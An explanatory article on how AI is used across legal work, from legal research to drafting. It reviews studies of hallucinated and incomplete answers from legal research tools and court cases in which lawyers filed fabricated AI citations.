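# AI in legal work: from finding sources to applying rules, and when it shapes the outcome

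## Which steps of legal work can AI do, and what are access and subsumption?

Lawyers and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for statutes and past judgments, sort and summarise case files, check whether facts satisfy a legal rule, estimate how a case will end, and write documents. Most current tools work on text. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of how people and AI detect fake evidence, lists research, drafting, summarising and classifying as the main applications. People without legal training use AI for similar tasks. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about AI and legal problems and found that 77.1% described drafting, 40.5% legal research and 32.0% document review (one post could describe several uses). In 9.8% of the posts, the AI worked through several steps of a task partly on its own.

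Public defenders, who represent defendants unable to pay for a lawyer, also do other kinds of legal work, such as appearing in court, talking to clients and planning a defence. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), most participating defenders saw potential for AI in investigating evidence and in legal research and writing. These tasks provide the materials and wording for a legal decision, and some come much closer than others to making the decision itself.

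### The parts of a legal decision

To decide a claim, a court finds the rule, establishes the facts, checks whether the facts meet each condition in the rule, and states the consequence. The conditions are called elements, and the consequence follows only if the facts meet all of them. Legal theorists have long described this as a syllogism, with the rule as major premise, the facts as minor premise and the judgment as conclusion.

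A small debt case shows the parts. Suppose a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts from lenders and collects them for itself, sues a credit card holder who never replies. If the buyer's papers are in order, the court can then give a default judgment, meaning a judgment without a contest. The example is based on the California cases that Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used to test an AI assistant for court staff in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Three of the elements in those cases concern time. The complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit, must give the date of the last payment; a sworn declaration must contain evidence for that date; and the buyer must have filed within four years of it. A claim filed later than that fails, even if the debt is real.

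German lawyers learn to write out such reasoning in four steps. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for AI in German law, describes these steps as the German version of the syllogism. Law students in English-speaking countries learn a similar method called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion).

| German step | IRAC step | In the debt case |
|---|---|---|
| *Obersatz* (the question) | Issue | Did the buyer sue in time? |
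| *Definition* (what the rule's elements mean) | Rule | Filing must come within four years of the last payment, and a payment is money from the debtor |
| *Subsumtion* (the facts under the elements) | Application | The debtor last paid in March 2018 and the buyer filed in February 2023 |
| *Ergebnis* (the result) | Conclusion | The claim is too late and the court refuses judgment |

The match is close but not exact. Common-law rules often come from earlier judgments, so a lawyer may have to construct the rule, and argue by analogy from one case to another, before applying it. In Germany, students practise an "opinion style" that ends with the result, while courts write in a "judgment style" that opens with it. In either order, the third step is the easiest to fake. Nagl and colleagues point out that fluent prose can hide its absence, because an answer that states the rule and a result looks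 complete even if it doesn't connect the two.

The third step, subsumption, is deciding whether the facts of a case meet the conditions of a legal rule. German lawyers also use the word more broadly, for the whole method. How hard this step is depends on the rule's wording. A rule in the strict sense sets precise conditions, such as "within four years". A standard, such as "within a reasonable time", requires judgment, and two competent judges may disagree about whether it is met without either being mistaken.

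Critics of the syllogism object that it makes law look mechanical, when the hard part is settling the premises. They have a point even in the debt case, where subtracting one date from another is trivial but somebody first has to decide what counts as a payment.

### Six stages, from search to draft

AI tools now exist for every part of this process. They fall into six stages, which differ in what the tool produces and what the person receiving the output can no longer see.

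| Stage | What the AI produces | What the person still sees | What drops out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for law | A list of statutes and judgments, or an answer with citations | The sources on the list | Sources that the search missed |
| 2. Triage of documents or cases | A ranking, a label or a pile | The items near the top | The items near the bottom, or outside the selection |
| 3. Extraction and summary | A date, a quotation, a short account | The extract, and the original if someone opens it | Context and qualifications |
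| 4. Classification of facts under elements | "Satisfied" or "not satisfied" | The answer and any reasons or quotations | Other readings of the facts or the rule |
| 5. Recommendation or prediction | A proposed result, a score, a probability | The result, sometimes with factors | Which element carried it, and how doubtful that element was |
| 6. Drafting | A letter, contract, brief or judgment | Finished prose | Whether anyone decided the points that the prose asserts |

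Stages 1 to 3 are access, which means finding, selecting and condensing the legal sources and case documents on which a decision will rest. This is different from access to justice, which concerns who can afford to bring or defend a case. Stage 4 is subsumption, and stage 5 builds on it. Drafting belongs to neither category, because a draft can record a decision someone has already made or supply the decision when no one has made it yet.

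An invented file for the debt case is 55 pages long, about the average that Worledge and colleagues found. The buyer filed in February 2023. Page 41, a scanned account history, shows the debtor's last payment in March 2018 and a credit in March 2019, which the lender posted when it cancelled a late fee. The complaint gives March 2019 as the date of the last payment, and an employee of the buyer repeats that date in the sworn declaration. The four years actually ran out in March 2022, before the buyer filed. If they were counted from the 2019 credit, the buyer would have filed a few weeks before the deadline.

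A court clerk first looks up the law, asking a research tool how long the buyer had to sue. Older tools return a list of documents. Newer ones often write an answer using a language model, which is software that generates text from patterns it has learned in large amounts of writing. In retrieval-augmented generation, the tool first searches for documents, and the model then answers from them. This ties the answer to sources but doesn't guarantee that it reflects them accurately. A hallucination is output that invents a source or states something the cited source does not support, such as claiming a six-year limit and citing a statute that sets a four-year limit.

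Triage means sorting documents or cases by relevance, type or urgency, and it determines what a person reads first or at all. It can happen twice in the debt case. Software may put the whole request on a routine pile, and it may select the pages in the file that seem relevant to the payment date. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built passed on either 4 or 10 pages, depending on the requirement. Such a selection can be measured by recall, the share of the relevant items that the system finds, and precision, the share of the items it flags that are relevant. If four pages in the file matter and the system picks ten, including three of the four, recall is 75% and precision is 30%. Low precision is an obvious nuisance; a research attorney in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* put the useful share of an ordinary keyword search at about 5%. Low recall is harder to notice, because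 the reader doesn't see the pages the system missed.

The tool extracts a date from the selected pages. "Last payment: March 2018" is the right answer only if the credit of March 2019 was not a payment. Deciding whether it was is a small piece of subsumption inside an access task. The two also overlap because nobody can pick out the relevant facts without some idea of the rule.

Classification then labels the element itself, here as "not satisfied". Some legal software leaves this step to its user. *Automatische Rechtspflege* (Fries 2018) describes German *Subsumtionsautomaten*, online tools that turn the elements of a claim into plain questions, collect the user's answers and report the chances of success. A typical use is claiming compensation for a delayed flight. If such a form asks "When was the last payment?", the person who fills it in has done the difficult part. A language model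 that reads the file also does that part.

Once the elements are settled, a system can recommend a result, in this case refusing the judgment. One failed element is enough to refuse, so a recommendation to grant depends on getting every element right and is less reliable than it looks. If a system classifies each of seven elements correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right in about 70% of cases (0.95 to the seventh power).

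A prediction is something else, an estimate of what a court will do, usually from patterns in past cases. Much of the research that goes by this name does not forecast anything. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers and found 12 that used data suited to predicting a future decision. Most of the others gave a model the facts section of a finished judgment and had it name the outcome of that same judgment. A lawyer advising a client has no such text. Judges write it at the end, after choosing between the parties' accounts and keeping the facts that matter for the rule they apply, so part of the subsumption is already in it. The gap in performance is large. In one experiment with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments and 0.64 on facts that the court had published beforehand.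 (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R); a perfect score is 1.)

An accurate prediction of a court's decision can still be a poor guide to the law. If the court's staff have usually failed to notice when claims were filed too late, a model trained on their decisions will correctly predict that the debt buyer will win with a late claim.

Drafting is the last step. A clerk who has already found that the claim was brought too late can have the software write an order refusing judgment, and the text then records the clerk's decision. But if the clerk starts by requesting a default judgment for the buyer, the software may return a polished draft saying that the buyer sued in time. Nobody has checked that, so the classification comes from the software. Many products make this shortcut easy. According to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), legal platforms often combine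 research and drafting, so they generate a document directly from the authorities or case materials they have retrieved.

### Three ways to the same wrong judgment

In the debt case, the correct answer is to refuse the request. There are at least three separate ways an AI system could come to recommend that the court grant it.

Suppose first that page 41 is not among the ten selected pages. The model then receives only the complaint and the sworn declaration, which both give the date as March 2019. It classifies the element as satisfied and quotes both documents accurately. A clerk who checks the quotations will find no errors. To discover the problem, she would have to read the pages the system left out, which is the work it was supposed to save her.

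In another version, the selection includes page 41, but text recognition turns "2018" in the scan into "2019", so the account history seems to confirm the complaint. This mistake is easy to catch if the tool links to the original page and the clerk checks the date in the scan instead of the transcribed one.

The system might instead have the whole page and quote it correctly, including both dates, but treat the cancelled fee as a payment. The clerk can see the entry, but she will object only if she knows what "payment" means in this rule and stops to ask whether the fee counts.

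All three produce the same order against the same debtor, so the order doesn't show which one occurred. A court therefore cannot use an accuracy figure for the final answer to work out what to repair. A safeguard that works at one stage may also do nothing at another. For example, citations help a great deal with the misread date but hardly at all with the missing page.

### Error, deference and review

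Whether a wrong output does harm also depends on who receives it. For a precise rule, an error is an output that differs from what the rule and the true facts require. For a standard, someone has to decide whose judgment counts as correct, and the measured error rate depends partly on that choice.

Deference is the degree to which a person's decision follows the AI's output, whether the output is right or wrong. It can leave people better off, as when a clerk adopts a correct "not satisfied" that she would have missed, which helps the debtor. Over-reliance is the narrower problem of accepting a wrong output in a case that the person would have decided correctly without it. Researchers cannot observe over-reliance directly, because the same clerk cannot review a file for the first time both with and without the AI. A high rate of agreement between people and software is weak evidence of over-reliance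 on its own, so researchers need a comparison with people who work on the same cases unaided.

One explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even against other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, uses a definition from earlier research that distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, like the clerk who never turns to page 41. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction, like a clerk who has 2018 in front of her on the scan and still clicks "satisfied".

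Anchoring is the pull that a first figure, draft or suggestion exerts on a later judgment. It can affect even someone who has no special trust in machines and fully intends to check their output. McBride argues in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* that a system which writes a first draft is bound to have some effect on the final document. She adds that search and triage tools influence a lawyer's train of thought and the options the lawyer considers, even though these tools decide nothing. She infers these effects from how the tools work rather than measuring them, and their size may well differ between a list of cases and a finished judgment.

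Review is supposed to catch these errors. A person may check the output before anyone uses it, or an opponent or a court may check it later. In most litigation, the other side has a strong incentive to look for page 41. In a default case, no opponent appears, so any error the clerk misses will probably stand.

### Earlier ways of dividing the field

Others have classified legal AI differently, mostly for other purposes. Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, adapted the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. His seven levels run from no automation (0) through simple assistance such as word processing (1), advanced assistance (2) and semi-autonomous systems (3) to autonomy within one field of law (4), in all of law (5), and beyond human ability (6). He admits that the borders between the lower levels rest on a test of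 reasonableness. A bigger problem for judging influence on a decision is that his examples for level 2 include both searching in ordinary language, which gives the lawyer something to read, and predicting cases by machine learning, which gives her an answer.

Classifications by task come closer. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) reviews two older schemes. One sorts digital legal services by the role AI plays in them, from dispute platforms without algorithms to autonomous online courts. The other, from *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022), distinguishes between identifying an outcome in a text, categorising judgments by outcome, and forecasting outcomes. This second scheme helps expose false claims of prediction, but it does not cover search, triage or drafting.

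The model most similar to the six stages comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. One system can automate each function to a different degree. Researchers have since applied the model well outside engineering, for instance to checking patients' medication lists in *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*.

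Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, applied it to judges. At the lowest degree of automation for acquiring information in their scheme, the computer gathers material and offers filters; at the highest, it filters and ranks the material without displaying anything. They asked 296 people in Lithuania which degree would be fairest at each step. Respondents favoured an intermediate degree for acquiring information and lower degrees for every later step. The survey measured what people think is fair, not how often anyone gets a case wrong.

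The four functions have two drawbacks for legal work. Analysis includes both summarizing the file, which is access, and deciding that an element is met, which is subsumption, so it doesn't separate the two. Writing up a verdict counts as carrying out a decision, so there is no category for a draft that supplies the decision itself.

*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) concludes that automating the model's acquisition, analysis and execution steps tends to bring more benefits and fewer problems than automating the choice. One reason, according to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), is that when a machine proposes a decision, its operator must decide whether to comply, so much depends on whether she trusts the machine to the right degree. Help with acquiring and analysing information can improve performance even when it is only 70% reliable.

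These findings concern human-machine work in general, and it would be rash to apply them directly to law, where a single page can decide the case. A clerk can disagree with a proposal to grant the judgment, but if the search leaves out page 41, nothing on her screen shows her that it is missing.

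## What goes wrong when AI searches for the law?

When a legal search misses a judgment, nothing in the results shows the gap, just as nothing showed that page 41 was missing. In the debt case, the clerk may know that the buyer had four years to sue but still need to find out whether a cancelled late fee counts as a payment. She asks a research tool, which returns three paragraphs with six citations.

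Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds texts and a model answers from them. Mistakes can occur at five points.

### From the question to the cited answer

The first thing that can go wrong is the wording of the query. If the clerk asks why a cancelled fee restarts the four years, she has already assumed that it does, and the model's answer may repeat her assumption. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives the example of a question about how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, makes companies submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such rule, but many systems answered as if it did. Products also limit how much a user can explain. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested two commercial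 tools for comparing state laws. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters and Westlaw's tool only 300, so the researchers had to condense the background to their questions for Westlaw.

The tool then searches an index, the collection of texts it can reach. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson looked up 27,949 citations from American appellate briefs in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. About a tenth returned nothing, mostly because they used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has displaced it.

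The system then ranks the texts. Older methods count the words that a text shares with the question and give more weight to rare ones. Newer methods turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for texts whose numbers are close to those of the question. Both measure how closely a text resembles the question, not whether it has legal authority. As Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?*, a passage can closely match the clerk's question but come from the wrong state, predate a change in the law, or state a rule for special cases. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge, probably because the words "Luther" and "judge" occur in the text.

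The model receives only the top search results, often as excerpts, so it may miss an exception or a definition in another section of the statute. STARA, a research tool from Stanford, addresses this by attaching definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each section before a model judges its relevance. The model may also ignore part of what it receives. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines legal agents, which are models that choose their own searches and work through the results over many steps. In one error it describes, an agent gets five relevant statutes from a search and reads only the first.

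In the last step, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. It can misreport a judgment even when it has retrieved the right one. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's assistant stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it attributed to a court a policy that the defendant had announced.

### Four kinds of error

**An invented authority** is a citation to a case or statute that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share that were false fell from about 25% with the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures include only citations that led to no case or to a case with a different name, so the true share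 of bad citations was higher. OpenAI has since released newer models.

This error is the easiest to detect because a single lookup is usually enough to confirm it. Liu and colleagues also tested automatic checking on 1,300 short excerpts in which some citations were wrong. An agent running on GPT-5 found all the non-existent cases and mismatched names, 83% of the misrepresented holdings, and 53% of the wrong page numbers. But even the easy check depends on a good database. The agent wrongly flagged 25% of 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not resolve, and 66% when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

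*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. Such a count overrepresents errors that an opponent or a judge can quickly expose, so it probably also distorts the public's view of what goes wrong.

**A real authority cited for something it does not say** takes longer to find, because the link works and the case exists. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment that struck it down. To catch the error, someone has to open the judgment and read as far as the ruling. Software can help, but it also raises false alarms. In a test where half of the brief excerpts contained planted errors, the GPT-5 agent found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a commercial agent running on Claude Opus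 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. False alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary briefs, where errors are less common.

**Outdated law** was once correct, and its source may match what the tool reports. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI stated the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a case that described the old test but that no court had overturned. Lawyers normally catch outdated cases with a citator, a service that flags decisions later courts have rejected, but the citator showed a positive symbol for this case. Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled decision without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product removed citations that had a warning flag but kept the sentences that relied on them, which would hide the warning from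 readers.

**An omitted authority** can go unnoticed even if a lawyer checks every citation in the answer. To find it, she has to search again by another route, and she can't tell when to stop because she doesn't know how many relevant authorities exist.

Researchers have the same difficulty, since they can measure omissions only against a complete list. A nearly complete one exists for American unemployment insurance. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months recording how the fifty states handle about a hundred points of law. Afane and colleagues used this work to test STARA and the survey tools from Westlaw and Lexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state lets unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits.

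| Tool | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 29% | 69% | 64% |
| Westlaw AI | 91% | 50% | 58% |
| STARA | 87% | 76% | 83% |

Lexis+ AI missed about seven in ten of the laws on the department's list. Westlaw's tool missed few, but half of the laws it reported were not on the list.

The list itself turned out to have gaps. The department named ten states with programs or laws on self-employment assistance; STARA found nine of them and five more, which the researchers confirmed. After they corrected for such gaps throughout, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores, and some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, so the difference between the products may be overstated. Gaps in the list can't explain the low recall, however. Even if all 97 of Lexis+ AI's apparent false positives were real laws that the department had overlooked,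 the tool's recall would stay below 40%.

### The Stanford test of 2024

Most discussions of error rates in legal research still refer to *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues, the first systematic test of commercial tools. LexisNexis was then advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers wrote 202 queries and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or on recent changes, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran the queries between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another person graded a sample of 48 and agreed with the first grades in 85% of cases.

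An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

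GPT-4, working without any search, hallucinated more often than all three legal research tools. Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors. Ask Practical Law AI could search only guidance written by the company's own lawyers, which explains many of its incomplete answers.

The graders counted an answer as correct if what it said was true and relevant, even if it addressed only part of the question. An answer that left out a decisive case could therefore pass as accurate, so the 17% and 33% rates reflect the more visible errors. The makers have also changed the products since the test. LexisNexis released a second version within weeks.

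### What newer tests find

The numbers since then don't form a trend. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks, and each test particular tools at one point in time.

Das and colleagues ran the study closest in design to the Stanford one. They combined two search methods with four models and asked the resulting eight systems 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. Most of the faulty answers had only one such claim, which makes them harder to spot than answers that are wrong throughout. The newest model tested was GPT-5, and several generations of models have followed it since.

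Their results also isolate the search step. GPT-5 gave faulty answers to 8% of the civil code questions with word matching and 22% with embeddings. But on 71 new civil code questions from a legal expert, 34% of its answers were faulty with word matching and 25% with embeddings. The choice of search method can change the answers a good deal, but this evidence doesn't show which method is better.

The two tests gave different results on questions with a false premise. In the Stanford test, the tools were most accurate on these questions, partly because the graders accepted refusals that mentioned the lack of sources. In the expert's GDPR test, GPT-5 with word matching failed on 31% of questions with a false premise, compared with 16% of general research questions.

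*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a much stricter standard. Fifteen practising attorneys helped write and review 413 questions on US law. Each question had a list of elements, nine on average, that a correct answer must contain. An answer passed only if it had every element and every cited link led to the right source. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 worked as agents with access to the web and CourtListener. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers passing, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 40.0%. Without tools, 8.7% of Opus 4.8's answers passed.

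The same model earned 85.4% of the available points, so it typically failed by giving a good answer with something missing. Across all models, only 4.3% of runs contained every required element but failed solely because of a bad source. Far more left out or misstated a statute, a controlling case or the central conclusion. More searching did not fix this. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed on 15.5%, while Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls.

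These scores are already out of date. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's public leaderboard rose from 48% in July to 55% in October 2026, and the leading developers have released newer models since. How far the scores fall below a human standard is also unclear, because Drozdov and colleagues compared the models with one another and not with lawyers answering the same questions. Their agents also had to use a free case database with no citator, a handicap that a law firm would not accept.

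Zhou and colleagues reported the most alarming figures in a test of legal agents published in September 2026. They sort errors into 27 types. Nineteen concern the law and the facts, including invented sources, misapplied citations, omitted exceptions and wrong deadlines. The other eight concern how the agent works, such as settling on a conclusion too early, forgetting the user's request or misreading a search result. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open Qwen models in three agent frameworks each, plus three smaller models specialised in Chinese law. The lowest error rate among the 18 set-ups was 89.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 ranged from 90.9% to 92.0%, and the weakest set-up reached 98.7%.

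This does not show a decline from the Stanford results. A run counted as hallucinated if it contained any of the 27 errors at any step, even when the final answer was right. The 3,414 problems, all in Chinese law, were also unusually hard. For the questions with fixed answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. GPT-5.4 was also not OpenAI's newest model, since GPT-5.5 had already appeared in *Legal Research Bench*.

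Their more useful finding is that, on questions with fixed answers, an average of 68% of the runs that ended correctly still contained at least one legal error in the reasoning. A lawyer who adopts the reasoning along with the conclusion also adopts the error. The 27 error types include no separate category for outdated law or for a missing authority, so they provide little information about the two errors that are hardest to see.

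### How ranking can matter when every statement is true

Suppose courts disagree about cancelled fees. One line of cases treats any credit on an account as a payment, which restarts the four-year period for suing. Another counts only money from the debtor. A lawyer for the debtor asks the tool whether "a credit to the account" extends the time to sue. Judgments in the first line use almost the same words, while those in the second use the phrase "voluntary payment by the obligor". The tool ranks the first line higher and passes five of its judgments to the model, which summarises them correctly. The lawyer concludes that the defence is weak and advises her client to settle.

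Every sentence in that answer is true, and checking the citations would confirm each one. Keyword searches have always had this weakness, but they return a list, so a lawyer can see there are more results and keep reading. A written answer built from five passages doesn't show her the results that came after them.

Researchers have measured parts of this chain. The comparison by Das and colleagues shows that changing the search method changes what the same model writes, and Afane and colleagues show that commercial tools can miss most of the relevant provisions. Agents have particular trouble with conflicting authorities. In *Legal Research Bench*, they passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others, and every model showed this gap.

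The rest is inference, because none of these tests gave lawyers the results and tracked what they argued or how the court decided. The effect could be small in a contested case, where the other side has a strong reason to cite the second line. It could be larger in advice that leads to a settlement, because no opponent or judge reviews that advice. A direct test would give lawyers the same file and the same database, vary only the order of the results, and compare the cases they cite and the advice they give.

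## Do lawyers check what AI gives them?

A false citation does no harm if the lawyer checks the case and deletes the citation. Courts have found more than 2,000 instances of lawyers and litigants skipping that check. Nobody knows how many lawyers do check, because judges rarely have a reason to comment on a brief whose citations are sound.

### What the court records contain

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database, AI Hallucination Cases, of the failures that courts have noticed. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions. He includes decisions that find or imply that a party relied on content that AI made up. He also includes some in which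 someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he describes as a judgment call.

The United States had 1,116 of the list's roughly 1,600 entries in June 2026, followed by Canada with 173, Australia with 74 and Britain with 59, as The Straits Times reported in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). These figures partly reflect how easy it is to search each country's decisions. They also depend on which cases the compiler includes. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones.

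Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, has the most recent breakdown by type of party. It downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Only 117 of the 587 include the tool's name. About half of those list ChatGPT or another GPT model, but 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers.

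None of this gives an error rate, which would be the number of filings that contain false AI content divided by the number written with AI. The database supplies neither figure. Its count of filings with false content is too low for reasons listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026): many errors go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The number of filings written with AI is unknown but has clearly grown. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by AI-text detectors rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. With growth like that, the number of errors would rise steeply even if users stayed as careful as before.

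The count has been falling lately. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the drop mainly to better models and tools. Some of it may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent months. Even if the drop is real, it doesn't show that lawyers are checking more, because a lawyer who never checks will also get caught less often once her software invents fewer cases.

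LawDistrict, a commercial site, sorted 3,609 errors from American cases by type. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. Other mistakes hardly ever reach such a list, and the other side has no reason to complain about those that help it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

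### Flycatcher: a client loses by default

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla devoted most of a 33-page opinion to how one lawyer checked, or failed to check, his citations. Flycatcher had sued a group of companies in a federal court in New York over trademarks and allegedly stolen goods. In June 2025, one of those companies, Affable Avenue, asked the court to dismiss the case.

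Two days later, the lawyer for Top Experience, another defendant, emailed Affable's lawyer a list of at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the quotations attributed to them. Top was also asking for dismissal, so both lawyers wanted the same result. Top's lawyer gave Affable's lawyer a chance to withdraw the brief. Affable's lawyer instead asked him to check a corrected draft, and falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem. Top's lawyer then told the court himself.

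Failla ordered an explanation. The response attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The quotation actually came from an article about *Mata* on a law firm's website. In August, while facing possible sanctions, Affable's lawyer offered the court another brief. It cited one more nonexistent case, which Top's lawyer also found.

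At a hearing, Affable's lawyer described his method under oath. He had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with some AI features. He then ran some of the arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and ran it through AI again. He suggested that the software had introduced the false citations at some point in these three rounds. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were invented, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

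Failla did not believe the lawyer's claim about the checkers. She found that AI had produced the false citations and that he had failed to verify them. Even if true, his story would not have excused him, because lawyers must read the cases they cite. He could have read them for free at a bar association library, which had both Westlaw and Lexis, but he said he had no time.

In February 2026, she struck out Affable's papers and entered a default judgment against it, leaving the amount of damages for later. Affable lost because its lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings, and a client is bound by what its lawyer does. The 14 cases had not misled her about the law. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that the company's remaining option is probably to sue the lawyer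 for malpractice.

### Dec: an opponent misses the errors

The errors in *Dec v. Mullin* (2026) were smaller and did not affect the result. Danuta Dec, a Polish citizen living in the United States, sought a waiver of the ten years she would have to wait abroad before she could get a visa. The immigration agency refused, and she appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Seventh Circuit. Her lawyer's opening brief cited two cases that did not exist and included a made-up quotation. The government's lawyers did not point this out.

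When the judges asked about the citations at oral argument, Dec's lawyer could not explain them. She later wrote that she did not use AI and had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The court found her denial plausible, partly because there were few errors and they were mainly in citations for the standard of review, which nobody disputed. It admonished her publicly but imposed no other sanction. Dec lost because a statute bars courts from reviewing such waiver decisions, so real citations would not have changed the outcome.

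The court also said that the other side's failure to catch the errors gave it pause, "albeit to a lesser degree". EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) presents this as a possible step towards a duty to check an opponent's citations. The remark is weak support for that reading, since it was one sentence and came with no sanction or rule. It does show the limits of relying on an opponent to catch errors, because an opponent has little reason to look up a case that supports something both sides accept.

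Other recent cases are similar. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, also in the Seventh Circuit, about half of the cited cases did not exist or were mislabeled. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the court discovered the problems, rejected the appeal on its merits and sanctioned the lawyer. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000, but still granted part of his motion.

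In these cases, false citations changed the result only when the court punished the client for them. But these are all cases in which somebody noticed. If an invented case ever persuades a judge and nobody looks it up, the decision won't appear in any database of false citations.

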